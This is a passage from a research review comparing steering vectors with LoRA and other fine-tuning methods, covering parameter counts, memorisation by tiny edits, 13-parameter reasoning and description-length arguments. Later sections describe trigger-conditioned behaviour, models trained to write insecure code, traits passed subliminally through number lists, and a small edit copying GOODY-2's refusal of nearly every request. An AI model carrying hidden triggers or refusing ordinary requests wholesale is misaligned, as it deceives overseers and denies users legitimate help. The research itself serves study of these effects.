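| LoReFT, rank 8 | (2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8) × 32 | 2,097,408 |
| Prefix of ten tokens | 10 × 2 × 4,096 × 32 | 2,621,440 |
| LoRA, rank 8, on query and value matrices | 2 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) × 32 | 4,194,304 |
| Full update of the same matrices | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 32 | 1,073,741,824 |

The order of the middle rows depends on the settings. In Li and Liang's experiments, the best prefix length was 10 tokens for describing tables in words with GPT-2 and 200 for summarising articles. A 200-token prefix on this larger model would have 52 million parameters, more than twelve times as many as rank-8 LoRA.

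At the other extreme, a one-token prefix and rank-one LoRA on one matrix per layer each have 262,144 parameters, exactly twice as many as the steering vectors. The prefix and LoRA still compute different functions despite their equal parameter counts, and both differ from the steering vector. The steering vector adds a constant, while LoRA adds a vector in proportion to a measurement of the input. The prefix pulls the output towards a vector by an amount that depends on how much attention the prefix receives relative to the other tokens.

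### Similar curves from different methods

Xu and colleagues make the most direct case for treating steering and fine-tuning as one operation. They write both as changes to a single formula:

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

W and b are a layer's original matrix and bias, and the multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the changes. LoRA changes only W, by adding a low-rank matrix. Steering changes only b. What the paper calls local weight fine-tuning changes both, without restricting the rank of the change to W. The comparison omits prefix tuning, which would fit the formula if a were the same for every input, since (1 − a)t + av would then be a rescaling of t plus a constant.

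They then measured what happens as the multiplier grows. The experiments used one layer each of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and covered a personality test, questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench. For each prompt, they prepared one answer that displayed the concept and one that displayed its opposite. Their preference measure compares the probabilities of the two answers. Their utility measure, meant to capture whether the model still writes sensible text, is based on the sum of those probabilities. If a model gives the answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, preference is 3 to 1 and the sum is 0.04. If steering changes them to 0.018 and 0.002, preference rises to 9 to 1 but the sum falls to 0.02.

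The curves had similar shapes for steering vectors, LoRA and local weight updates. Preference rose almost linearly at small multipliers and levelled off at larger ones. Utility was highest near a multiplier of zero and fell on both sides. Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that natural activations lie on or near a curved surface. On their account, a small push along the right direction changes the preference, but a large one moves the activation too far from the surface for later layers to process it properly.

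This explanation is plausible, and the results are useful for choosing how strongly to steer. But they do not show that the methods work by the same mechanism, because very different mechanisms would produce similar curves. Almost any smooth response looks straight when the change is small enough, and a large enough change of almost any kind takes a model outside the conditions it was trained for and spoils its output. Scaling up random vectors and random weight updates in the same way would show how much of the pattern is specific to methods that target a concept.

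The close fit between theory and data is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Xu and colleagues fitted a formula to each curve and usually explained more than 95% of the variation. But the formula for preference has nine adjustable constants, three for each side of zero, so it could fit many smooth curves. The measure of utility is also indirect, because it falls whenever the model moves probability to a third answer, even a sensible one.

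In their results on the personality test, Gemma scored 50% without any intervention and 53% with a difference-of-means vector, while trained vectors scored 97% or more and LoRA at least 99%. Yet the formula fitted the preference curve of the difference-of-means vector about as well as those of the trained vectors. We therefore can't infer what a vector does inside the model from the type of curve it follows.

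### Weight updates as activation shifts

Adila and colleagues compare the mathematics in more detail. They ask when changing the activation that enters a feed-forward network has the same effect as changing the network's weights. In most current language models this network is gated, which means that it calculates two lists of numbers from h and multiplies them together, entry by entry:

W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

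W_g and W_u produce the two lists, φ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and W_d turns the product into the output. We call the product m here, though m earlier meant a multiplier.

They use a first-order comparison, which keeps the direct effect of each small change and ignores the products of small changes. Steering the input by Δh changes the output by approximately

W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ W_gΔh + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_uΔh]

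where φ′ is the slope of φ. Fine-tuning changes it by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ (ΔW_g)h + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u)h]

The bracketed expressions have the same form, except that steering the input gives W_gΔh where changing the weights gives (ΔW_g)h, and likewise for W_u. Changing the last matrix, W_d, also adds the term (ΔW_d)m. Steering the input adds no such term, but steering the network's output can supply it.

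Interventions with the same form can still produce different values. To reproduce a given weight update exactly, a single Δh would have to satisfy both W_gΔh = (ΔW_g)h and W_uΔh = (ΔW_u)h. The vectors in these equations normally have many more entries than h, so usually no Δh satisfies both.

Matching a weight change by shifting the activation h can require a shift that depends on h. In a network with one number in place of each vector, no φ, and W_g = 2, W_u = 3 and W_d = 1, the output is 2h × 3h. When h is 1, the output is 6, and either raising W_g and W_u by 1% or adding 0.01 to h increases it to 6.1206. When h is 3, the weight change raises the output from 54 to 55.09, but adding 0.01 to h raises it only to 54.36. Matching the weight change here requires adding 0.03. The shift that works for every input is 0.01h.

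The same network shows why the changes must be small. When h is 1, the first-order formula predicts that adding 0.01 will raise the output by 0.12, and the true figure is 0.1206. If we add 1 instead, the formula predicts a rise of 12, but the true figure is 18. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence may not hold for large changes. The exact results given earlier, such as a steering vector equalling a bias, hold for changes of any size.

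### What "steering" means in the headline result

Based on this analysis, Adila and colleagues intervene after the whole layer has added its results to the residual stream. The feed-forward network's output was only 40–70% as large as the full activation there, so editing that output alone would miss much of the activation. In the previous section's comparison, this method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% of the parameters.

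In this result, the method called steering adds W₂φ(W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are thin trained matrices, rather than a constant vector. The main comparison also omits φ, so the change is W₂W₁h. This is the same type of function as LoRA's BAh, applied to the residual stream instead of inside a weight matrix. The result therefore shows that a low-rank function of the activation can nearly match full fine-tuning on these tasks, but not that a constant vector can.

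They tested constant vectors separately, with one per layer, and the average gap to full fine-tuning was between 1.7 and 4.7 points. Part of that larger gap could come from having far fewer parameters. Their rank-one version is a fairer comparison because it has only about twice as many parameters as the constant vectors. Its gaps were between 0.9 and 2.8 points, smaller than the constant vectors' gaps in three models and slightly larger in one.

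Constant vectors did surprisingly well on some tasks. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.6% with constant vectors and 86.4% with full fine-tuning. But on ListOps, which asks for the result of nested operations on lists of digits, Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% with constant vectors, 74.0% with the rank-8 method and 77.1% with full fine-tuning.

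### The skip connection

Both methods can use functions of the activation and still differ because of the skip connection, which carries the old activation around each part of a layer. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional example. A layer receives a number x and calculates F(x), which equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The skip connection adds x, so the output is (x + F(x), 0). For inputs of 2 and −2, the outputs are (4, 0) and (−2, 0).

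Suppose we want the second coordinate to hold F(x), which is 2 for the first input and 0 for the second. Changing the weights that write out F(x) can do this, but a linear edit to the finished output cannot, because it can only multiply 4 and −2 by the same number.

Suppose we want the second coordinate to hold a copy of the first, 4 and −2. The linear edit can do this. The weight update can't, because it can only add multiples of F(x), which is 0 when the target is −2. A constant vector fails at both tasks because it adds the same amount for each input.

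The example depends on tight limits on what each method may change. A nonlinear edit could solve the first task by setting negative outputs to zero and halving the rest. Retraining the weights inside F might solve the second in a larger network. Adila and colleagues also note that in practice x and F(x) may occupy different directions, in which case a linear edit could separate them.

They tested whether the difference matters in real models by training LoRA and their steering method together. The two updates tended to learn the same directions, and combining them helped little. They then forced the updates to write to perpendicular directions. With this constraint, the combination beat full fine-tuning and both methods alone in three of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points, and tied for best in two more. The two methods can express different functions in principle, but on these tasks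 they mostly found the same improvements.

### The choice of tokens

An ordinary weight matrix gives the same output for the same activation at any position. An intervention can treat positions differently, as *ReFT* does when it edits only the first and last few tokens of a prompt. *A Categorical Atlas* shows that such a selective edit cannot be folded into the neighbouring weights. The same is true of a steering vector added only after the prompt, although a vector added at every position is just a bias.

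Developers can also make LoRA selective, so selectivity does not separate steering from LoRA as methods. The same paper lists Activated LoRA alongside ReFT as an example. Such an update no longer merges into the weights, so it loses one of LoRA's original advantages.

### Differences of kind and of degree

We say that two methods differ in degree if raising a setting, such as the rank or the number of prefix tokens, would let one reproduce the other. By this test, the number of trained parameters is a difference of degree, and so is the number of new directions a method can add, at least for ordinary texts. Any of the methods can be applied to selected tokens, but the choice of tokens determines whether the result can be merged into the weights.

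A constant differs in kind from a function of the input. Making a steering vector larger, or adding one to every layer, does not make the vector vary with the text. Later layers do respond to it differently in different contexts, which may be why constant vectors sometimes come close to full fine-tuning. Prefix tuning also differs in kind from the other methods, because the prefix draws attention away from the text but cannot change which of the text's own tokens get more attention than others within a layer, however long the prefix is.

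LoRA and linear edits to activations are much closer. They compute the same type of function and differ only because they act in different places in a network with skip connections. For a single layer with restricted updates, this is a difference in kind, but it has had little practical effect in experiments so far.

These divisions do not match the distinction between interpretability and fine-tuning. The method that Adila and colleagues call steering has more in common with LoRA than with a difference-of-means vector. A difference-of-means vector has the same form as a vector trained only to raise a test score.

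## What does a tiny number of trained parameters prove?

Researchers often stress how small a fraction of a model's parameters they trained, such as 0.031% for LoReFT on LLaMA-7B. A small count alone doesn't establish that the edit changes the model only modestly, or that the model already had the ability the edit brings out. The second would be a discovery about the original model, not just a success at fine-tuning. Still, an edit of 13 numbers leaves much less room for doubt than an edit of 4,000.

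### One edit and 2,048 tokens of *Alice*

*ReFT* tests how much text one very small edit can store. The edit acts at one layer of LLaMA-7B, on the last token of a short, meaningless prompt. It sets the activation's position along one trained direction to one trained value, so it has 4,097 trained numbers (4,096 for the direction and one for the value). Because the prompt is always the same, the original activation is too, so the edit amounts to adding one fixed steering vector at that token.

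Training adjusted the edit until the model continued the prompt with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In most layers, an edit could make the model reproduce 2,048 tokens without a mistake. The edit happens once, but every later token can attend to the edited position, so the effect lasts for the whole passage.

The edit holds only part of the information needed to reproduce this text. Recall was much worse when the words were scrambled, and it stopped at about 128 tokens when the tokens were random. Specifying one random token from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so 128 of them take about 1,900 bits. At the same rate, 2,048 tokens would take about 30,700 bits. If the edit can supply roughly 1,900 bits, the frozen model supplies the other 94%, from its knowledge of English and perhaps from having seen the book in training.

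The true capacity is probably higher, since *ReFT* used training settings that nobody had tuned for this test. In a related experiment, a single edit of the same kind learned up to 256 pairs, each linking a made-up code to a random token. That comes to about 3,800 bits, so the model would still have to supply seven eighths of *Alice*. But LLaMA cannot have learned these invented pairs beforehand, so a very small edit can teach a model something new.

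*ReFT* compares its test with work by Fort (2023) on adversarial attacks that alter a model's activations. An attacker wants a small change to have a large effect, so researchers in that field would not assume that a small edit is harmless.

### What limits a crammed vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one vector at the start of the input until the frozen model could predict the text that followed. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens of published books. To separate the vector's contribution from the model's, they also tested random words and fan fiction published online after the model's release. The method worked equally well for the fan fiction, so it did not depend on the model having memorized the text. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

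They then measured the model's uncertainty about each text with and without the vector. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 counts as 3 bits of uncertainty, and a token with a probability of 1 counts as 0 bits. On average, the vector removed about 4,900 bits for the books, 4,800 for the fan fiction and 4,500 for the random words. The vector thus removes nearly the same number of bits whatever the text, and a predictable text can be longer because each of its tokens uses fewer of them.

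This limit is far below the vector's storage capacity. In Llama-3.2-1B, the vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, but it removed only about 2,100 bits of uncertainty.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in these results. Kuratov and colleagues had accepted 99% accuracy and supplied the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output, vectors trained this way to store 1,568 tokens reproduced only 40% of the text on average, because one early mistake spoils everything after it. Tarasov and colleagues instead lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect recall at each step. They still fitted an average of 1,438 tokens into one vector, so the main finding still holds.

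To find the source of the limit, they also cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them to repair the damage. One vector could hold 119 tokens for Qwen3-8B with a single layer, 625 with eight layers and 774 with all 36. The vector had the same number of trained parameters each time, so the difference came from how much text the frozen layers could reconstruct from it. Most of their other models showed the same trend, although the smallest did better with eight layers than with all 24.

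### Large side effects from small edits

A crammed vector can also damage the rest of the model's behaviour. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors to reproduce the passages in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, then gave Llama-3.1-8B each vector together with the full original passage. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where chance is 25%. On a test that required written answers, the model produced almost nothing usable, whereas a random vector did little harm.

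Stopping the first several layers from attending to the vector returned accuracy on HellaSwag to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The same early computations apparently carry the stored text and disrupt performance on other tasks.

Small edits can also change a model's manner in a wide range of conversations. *ReFT* trained 32,772 parameters in less than 30 seconds, using just five replies from GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every request on ethical grounds. When asked whether poodles or doodles are cuter, the edited Llama-2 model warned against trying to "manipulate or sway opinions". The paper gives only a few sample conversations and no scores, but these fit the other results, which also show that the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior will change.

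### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

The number of trained parameters limits how much new information an edit can hold. An edit with 4,097 numbers can store thousands of bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold only 208 bits, enough for about 14 random tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary, so an edit that small cannot contain the solutions to a set of mathematics problems.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained an edit of exactly this size. Ordinary LoRA cannot shrink so far, since even at rank one it needs about 3 million parameters for a Llama model of similar size. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix W with

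W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W. V holds the two input directions to which W responds most strongly, U holds the two matching output directions, and Σ holds the strength of each response. Each P is a small, fixed matrix of random numbers that mixes the two directions. Training sets only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which control how much of each random mixture to add. Many matrices share the same trained numbers, which reduces the total further. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 matrices of the edited kind, so with 13 trained numbers, each number controls about 15 matrices.

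They trained this model by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, and to 95% with 120. A single trained parameter added about four percentage points.

Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, achieved much less. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that the edit has to encode them all. A reward gives at most one bit per attempt, for right or wrong. Their run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem every time, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits. The explanation fits the cramming experiments, where every token the model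 would not have predicted unaided used up some of the vector's capacity.

The frozen model was the same in both cases, so the number of parameters needed depends on the training method as well as the model. Someone who had tried only supervised training would have thought the model was much further from solving these problems than it was.

The 15-point gain also depends on the test conditions. In a second set of experiments, with a different answer format and harder training problems, the same model's baseline on GSM8K was already 88.2%, and training 13 numbers raised it to 91.8%. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from adjusting to the test's format. The gains on harder problems are more impressive. Average accuracy over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers produced about two thirds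 of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. They also note that Qwen models need only about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same result. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 74% on GSM8K, while a Llama model of the same size reached 60%. One possible reason is that Qwen's original training included similar problems. If so, the edit may partly bring out memorized solutions, and we can learn little about language models in general from success with Qwen. The experiments also cover only mathematics.

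### Steering vectors trained to reason

The steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning are much larger than this. One vector per layer in Llama-3.1-8B adds up to 131,072 trained numbers, or about 2 million bits. That is enough to hold plenty of new information, so their argument for latent reasoning skills depends on assuming that such vectors only amplify existing features.

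The memorisation tests make it hard to use the assumption that a trained vector only amplifies what the model already has. A fixed vector made LLaMA produce 128 random tokens in an order that the model would not have learned in training. If this counts as amplification because the model already had features for the individual tokens, then any output does, and we learn nothing about reasoning in particular from the assumption.

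The scores don't settle the question either. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.5% with full fine-tuning, 70.4% with steering vectors and 74.2% with rank-4 LoRA. Sinii and colleagues conclude that LoRA closes the remaining gap because it can adjust what it adds to each activation. But when they trained and tested the same model on MATH, a harder set of problems, the scores were 27.4%, 22.1% and 24.3%, so LoRA closed less than half the gap. Where LoRA does better than steering vectors, it could be making finer use of existing features or adding new ones.

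Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K, while its instruction-tuned version scored 66.0%. An answer counted only if the model put it inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. The base model probably failed mainly because it rarely did this, so much of its improvement after training may come from learning the format.

In the follow-up study, Sinii and colleagues tested models on six sets of harder problems, sampling each token at random from the model's probabilities. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% before training, 42.9% with a steering vector at every layer and 43.8% with full fine-tuning. But the untrained model scored 24.8% when it chose the most probable token each time, so more than a third of the gain from steering was available without training any parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share was about 70%. Evidently, the vectors worked partly by making the model's choices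 less random.

They also trained vectors at one layer at a time. In Qwen, the vector one layer before the one that promotes "To" worked mostly through the final feed-forward network and had little effect on the model's attention patterns. It promoted words that describe working, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that begin code comments. We would expect such changes if training mainly altered style. But the most effective single vectors were in the middle of the network, where one vector could reach about 40%. Nobody has yet worked out how those operate.

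Sinii and colleagues then moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the basic version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-following version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Other transfers were weaker, and one made the receiving model worse. A successful transfer is better evidence of existing structure than a small parameter count, because the vector wasn't trained on the receiving model. A control experiment could strengthen this evidence by testing whether a vector trained to produce random text transfers equally well between the same models.

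### The description-length argument

The results with 13 parameters suggest a more careful argument, based on how many bits it takes to describe an edit:

1. The frozen model, the edit and the code that applies it together produce the new behaviour.
2. The edit takes only a few hundred bits to write down.
3. Without the model, any program that produced the behaviour would be very long.
4. The frozen model therefore supplies nearly all the information that the behaviour requires.
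5. The model therefore already had a feature for the behaviour, which the edit switched on.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the reasoning up to step 4 on a formal footing. The hypothesis in their title holds that language models learn nearly all their knowledge in the initial training, and that later training mostly selects a format. They define the complexity of a task T at a required score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, and write it C(T_δ). If the program may also use a model's weights θ, the complexity is C(T_δ | θ). The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

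I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The third premise matters because a short program can do some tasks without a model. A program that answers "yes" to every question is very short, so we learn nothing about a model's knowledge from a small edit that makes it do the same. Solving word problems at 90% accuracy is different, because the program would need to understand English and plan the steps of a solution.

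No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A small edit that succeeds therefore sets a low limit, while a failed attempt doesn't rule out a short program, because someone may later find a better method. Morris and colleagues got a lower limit for GSM8K with reinforcement learning than they would have with supervised training.

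Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated these limits for mathematics, translation and instruction-following. Models with only their initial training could perform well, but their best results typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After further training by the developers, programs several orders of magnitude shorter were enough, often just a few kilobytes. The model that Morris and colleagues used had already had this further training, so their 208 bits measure only the change from that model and exclude what the developers had to add earlier.

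### Has the real information been left out?

TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices contain many more than 13 numbers, but a computer can regenerate them from a short starting number called a seed. They would hide information about mathematics only if someone had tried many seeds and kept the best, and choosing the best of 1,000 seeds would add only about 10 bits. There is no sign of such a search, since Morris and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds when they chose the learning rate. The directions in U and V add nothing to the description because they come from the frozen model.

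The choice of settings can hide information in the same way. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each size of edit and kept the best, and that selection adds less than 3 bits. They also compared several ways of sharing the trained numbers between matrices, along with other design choices. These might add a few dozen bits in total, too few to change the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the 208 bits do not include the program that builds and applies the edit. A script of only 300 characters takes up 2,400 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the script but not standard software libraries. Some choice like this is unavoidable, because the length of a program depends on what the computer already provides. In theory, changing the computer's language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a program of several megabytes but could easily exceed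 208 bits.

The argument works only if the free software contains no information about the task. Suppose it included a complete copy of a fine-tuned model. One bit would then be enough to switch from the original model to the fine-tuned one, but we would learn nothing about the original from that bit. TinyLoRA meets the condition reasonably well, because it applies the same general procedure to any model and any training goal. We can therefore say that the behaviour lay within a few hundred bits of this model, provided that we add "using this method".

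### Why closeness does not imply a feature

Step 4 is about how much information the model supplied, whereas step 5 is about how the model stored it. There are 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², possible settings of 208 bits, and training found one that works. That setting may strengthen a single feature for careful reasoning, nudge many unrelated tendencies in nearly 200 matrices at once, or make the model more likely to recall solutions to similar problems. The description could be equally short in all these cases.

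Because the edit had so few trained parameters and Qwen still scored well on problems outside the training set, nearly all the competence it showed must have come from the frozen weights. This is good evidence that the ability was easy to bring out, which is interesting even if the edit doesn't correspond to a feature. To show that the ability depended on a particular direction or mechanism, a researcher would have to examine the model's internals, as Sinii and colleagues did when they traced the effects of their vectors.

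### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Researchers distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. The distinction matters for safety because people with little data or computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous ability that they could not teach. Testing a model before training cannot always determine whether it lacks an ability, because it may have the ability but not show it.

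Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by measuring how much useful information the model absorbs in training. Before each update, they record how many bits the current model needs to encode the correct answer to the next training example. They add these up, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost with the finished model. The result is the excess description length:

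EDL = Σ (cost of each answer before training on it − average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose we train two models on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, so their loss is 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops suddenly after five examples, so its total loss above the final level is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The second model's loss makes the same drop after 60 examples, so its total is 60 × 0.9, or 54 bits. Although both models end with the same loss, the first model's low total suggests that training elicited an ability it already had, while the second's higher total suggests that training taught it a new one.

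Donoway and colleagues also divide the total number of bits by the number of trained parameters to see whether a small edit is close to the limit of what its parameters can store. With 13 parameters, the two totals come to about 0.3 and 4.2 bits per parameter, which would both fit easily in 16-bit numbers.

Excess description length counts only what a model learns that carries over to new cases. If the answers are random, learning them does not help with new questions, so the total is close to zero. The 256 random pairs in the *ReFT* experiment would therefore add almost nothing to the total, even though the edit stored them. The cramming studies instead measured how much an edit can memorise.

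Quick early improvement can be misleading, because a model may have learned only what an answer should look like and may then learn the actual skill slowly or not at all. The models that hardly ever put their answers in a box are a likely example. Donoway and colleagues support their analysis mainly with proofs and simplified examples, and they state in a footnote that the measure concerns prediction and not "semantic or representation-level information". Even a very low total would therefore not show whether the model had a feature for the task.

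### A task that a prompt could not teach

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips, a task simple enough that the best possible performance can be calculated. Each training sequence came from a single coin, whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is then (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). After ten heads in a row, for example, the chance of another is 11/12.

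They then adapted the networks with a soft prompt, which is like a prefix but adds trained vectors only at the input. Six vectors were enough to make a network optimally predict flips of a coin with a 20% chance of heads. But when each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, no soft prompt reached optimal performance. Full fine-tuning did, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

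The reason is easiest to see with an ordinary prompt, which works like a record of earlier flips. A record of 20 heads and 80 tails gives a prediction of 21/102, or about 21%, and makes the network slow to change its estimate. This is nearly right for a coin whose chance of heads is known to be 20%. With two possible coins, the best prediction starts at 50%, rises to 68% after one head and never goes above 80%. No record of earlier flips produces these predictions, because more evidence about a coin narrows the network's estimate to a single value, and this task requires it to allow for two.

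The proof does not cover soft prompts, since trained vectors need not resemble any sequence of flips. In practice, soft prompts met the same limit, even with 25 vectors. The obstacle was not a shortage of trained parameters. In an LSTM, Genewein and colleagues matched the best possible performance by retraining only small matrices that carry flips into the network or predictions out of it, and these contain fewer numbers than the six-vector soft prompt. What a model can learn from an edit therefore depends on where the trained numbers act as well as on how many there are.

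They also tried soft prompts on an untrained transformer with random weights, which could not have learned any features of coins. A soft prompt of six vectors, with 768 trained numbers in total, made it predict flips almost as well as possible, both for coins with any chance of heads and for the two-coin task. This shows that a small trained input can produce a new skill in an untrained network. It does not explain how 13 parameters can improve a language model's reasoning, because coin flips are much simpler than mathematics problems.

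The untrained network's predictions, however, deteriorated rapidly after 50 flips, the length of the sequences used to train the prompt. When the network had already learned about coins, the soft prompt for a single coin still worked well after 200 flips. Testing an edit well beyond its training conditions may therefore reveal more about what the model had already learned than counting the edit's parameters.

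## Do fine-tuned models turn out to contain steering vectors?

Fine-tuning sometimes in effect trains a steering vector. When researchers compared some fine-tuned models with the originals, they found that training had mostly pushed activations in one direction, whatever the text. LoRA can add a different vector at every token, and full fine-tuning has even more freedom, but training used very little of that freedom in these models.

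Researchers can learn how a fine-tuned model works by measuring what training added to its activations. They can also fit a new vector that imitates the model's behaviour, but they learn less from a successful imitation, because a different internal change may produce the same behaviour.

### Conclusions that no training example states

Suppose we fine-tune a model on the distances between "City 12345" and various real cities. None of the examples identifies City 12345, but afterwards the model may be able to tell that it is Tokyo and answer other questions about it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, in which a model acts on a conclusion that follows from its training examples but appears in none of them.

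*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studied this task and three others in Gemma 3 12B. In one, the model saw inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, then had to describe the function. In another, it learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, then had to say which it preferred. In the third, the choice depended on a trigger in the prompt, and the model had to report that it had such a trigger.

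Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA on the feed-forward networks, either in every layer or in just one. Using a single layer usually worked as well or better. With LoRA in every layer, the model almost never drew the unstated conclusion about functions and cities, probably because it overfitted to the training examples. The team looked for steering vectors in the single-layer versions, which are also easier to study.

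### One direction at every token

They ran each fine-tuned model on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and recorded the vector that LoRA added at each of the last 20 tokens in each text. They then compared all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the three tasks without a trigger, the absolute value of the similarity was almost always close to 1, so LoRA used roughly one direction even though its rank of 64 allowed up to 64.

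Cosine similarity ignores length, so this does not yet show that LoRA adds a constant vector. Rank-one LoRA would get a perfect score on this measure even though the strength of its addition varies with the activation. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a constant vector would work. They extracted one vector by taking the first principal component, or best single summary, of LoRA's additions at 20 tokens, and another by scaling the 20 additions to the same length and averaging them. They set each vector's length to the average distance that LoRA's additions reached along it.

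On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched LoRA in early layers, but gave more variable results and generalised less well. Some of LoRA's success may therefore depend on adding more at some tokens than at others, a difference that averaging removes.

Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, and these matched or outperformed LoRA on every task without a trigger. For cities and functions, though, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, such as "City 12345". The vector was constant, but the researchers had specified when to apply it.

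They suggest that the model already represents the concept it has to learn, and that LoRA and steering-vector training both find that representation. The risk task fits this idea, since eight of the ten words that one extracted "safety" vector promoted most had to do with caution or reduction, in several languages. The function task fits less well. An obvious candidate for the existing representation is the activation for a function's real name minus the activation for its code name. Adding this difference works in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from it, and vectors trained from different random starting points had little in common with each other.

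### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In the trigger task, the model must choose riskily when the trigger is present and safely when it is absent. One fixed vector, always added at the last token, achieved nearly 100% accuracy on new examples, even though the task seems to need more than a constant.

The frozen model can supply the condition itself, because a steering vector can shift attention towards particular tokens. If the last token attends to the trigger, it will pick up information there only when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues tested this by restoring the last token's original queries in every layer, and the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary.

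However, only the conditional choice reduced to one vector. Neither LoRA nor the vector got the model to report that it had a trigger, and with either one the model did worse on this test than the original model. We therefore can't tell whether a constant vector could produce this kind of self-report.

### Models that describe their own training

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended this work to other cases where a model describes a learned behaviour that its training never described. They fine-tuned models to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to get a user to say "ring" or "spring" without the model saying the word. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that matched the training.

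One vector came from applying the principal-component method to LoRA's additions, and another came from training by gradient descent. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched.

| Method | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, every layer | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Extracted vector | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
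| Trained vector | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

The vectors came close to rank-one LoRA in every case. This is less surprising than the result with rank 64, because rank-one LoRA has only one direction. The table also shows that the size of the push along that direction hardly needs to vary with the text.

"Self-awareness" may be too strong a name for this. A vector that promotes the idea of risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without any knowledge of its own habits. The comparison between tasks supports this reading. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and when Bozoukov and colleagues used one in place of the other, only 10–22% of answers matched. These vectors therefore don't represent a general direction for self-knowledge, if one exists.

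### How lists of numbers transmit a love of cats

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait. For example, a "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then writes lists of numbers. Researchers remove any list that might refer to cats and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the instructions. After fine-tuning, it often names cats as its favourite animal.

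Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the numbers transmit a steering vector. They computed a teacher vector, which is the teacher's average activations under the cat-loving instructions minus those under neutral instructions, and a student vector, which is the fine-tuned student's average activations minus the original model's. The student vector grew steadily more similar to the teacher vector during training. In a control student trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

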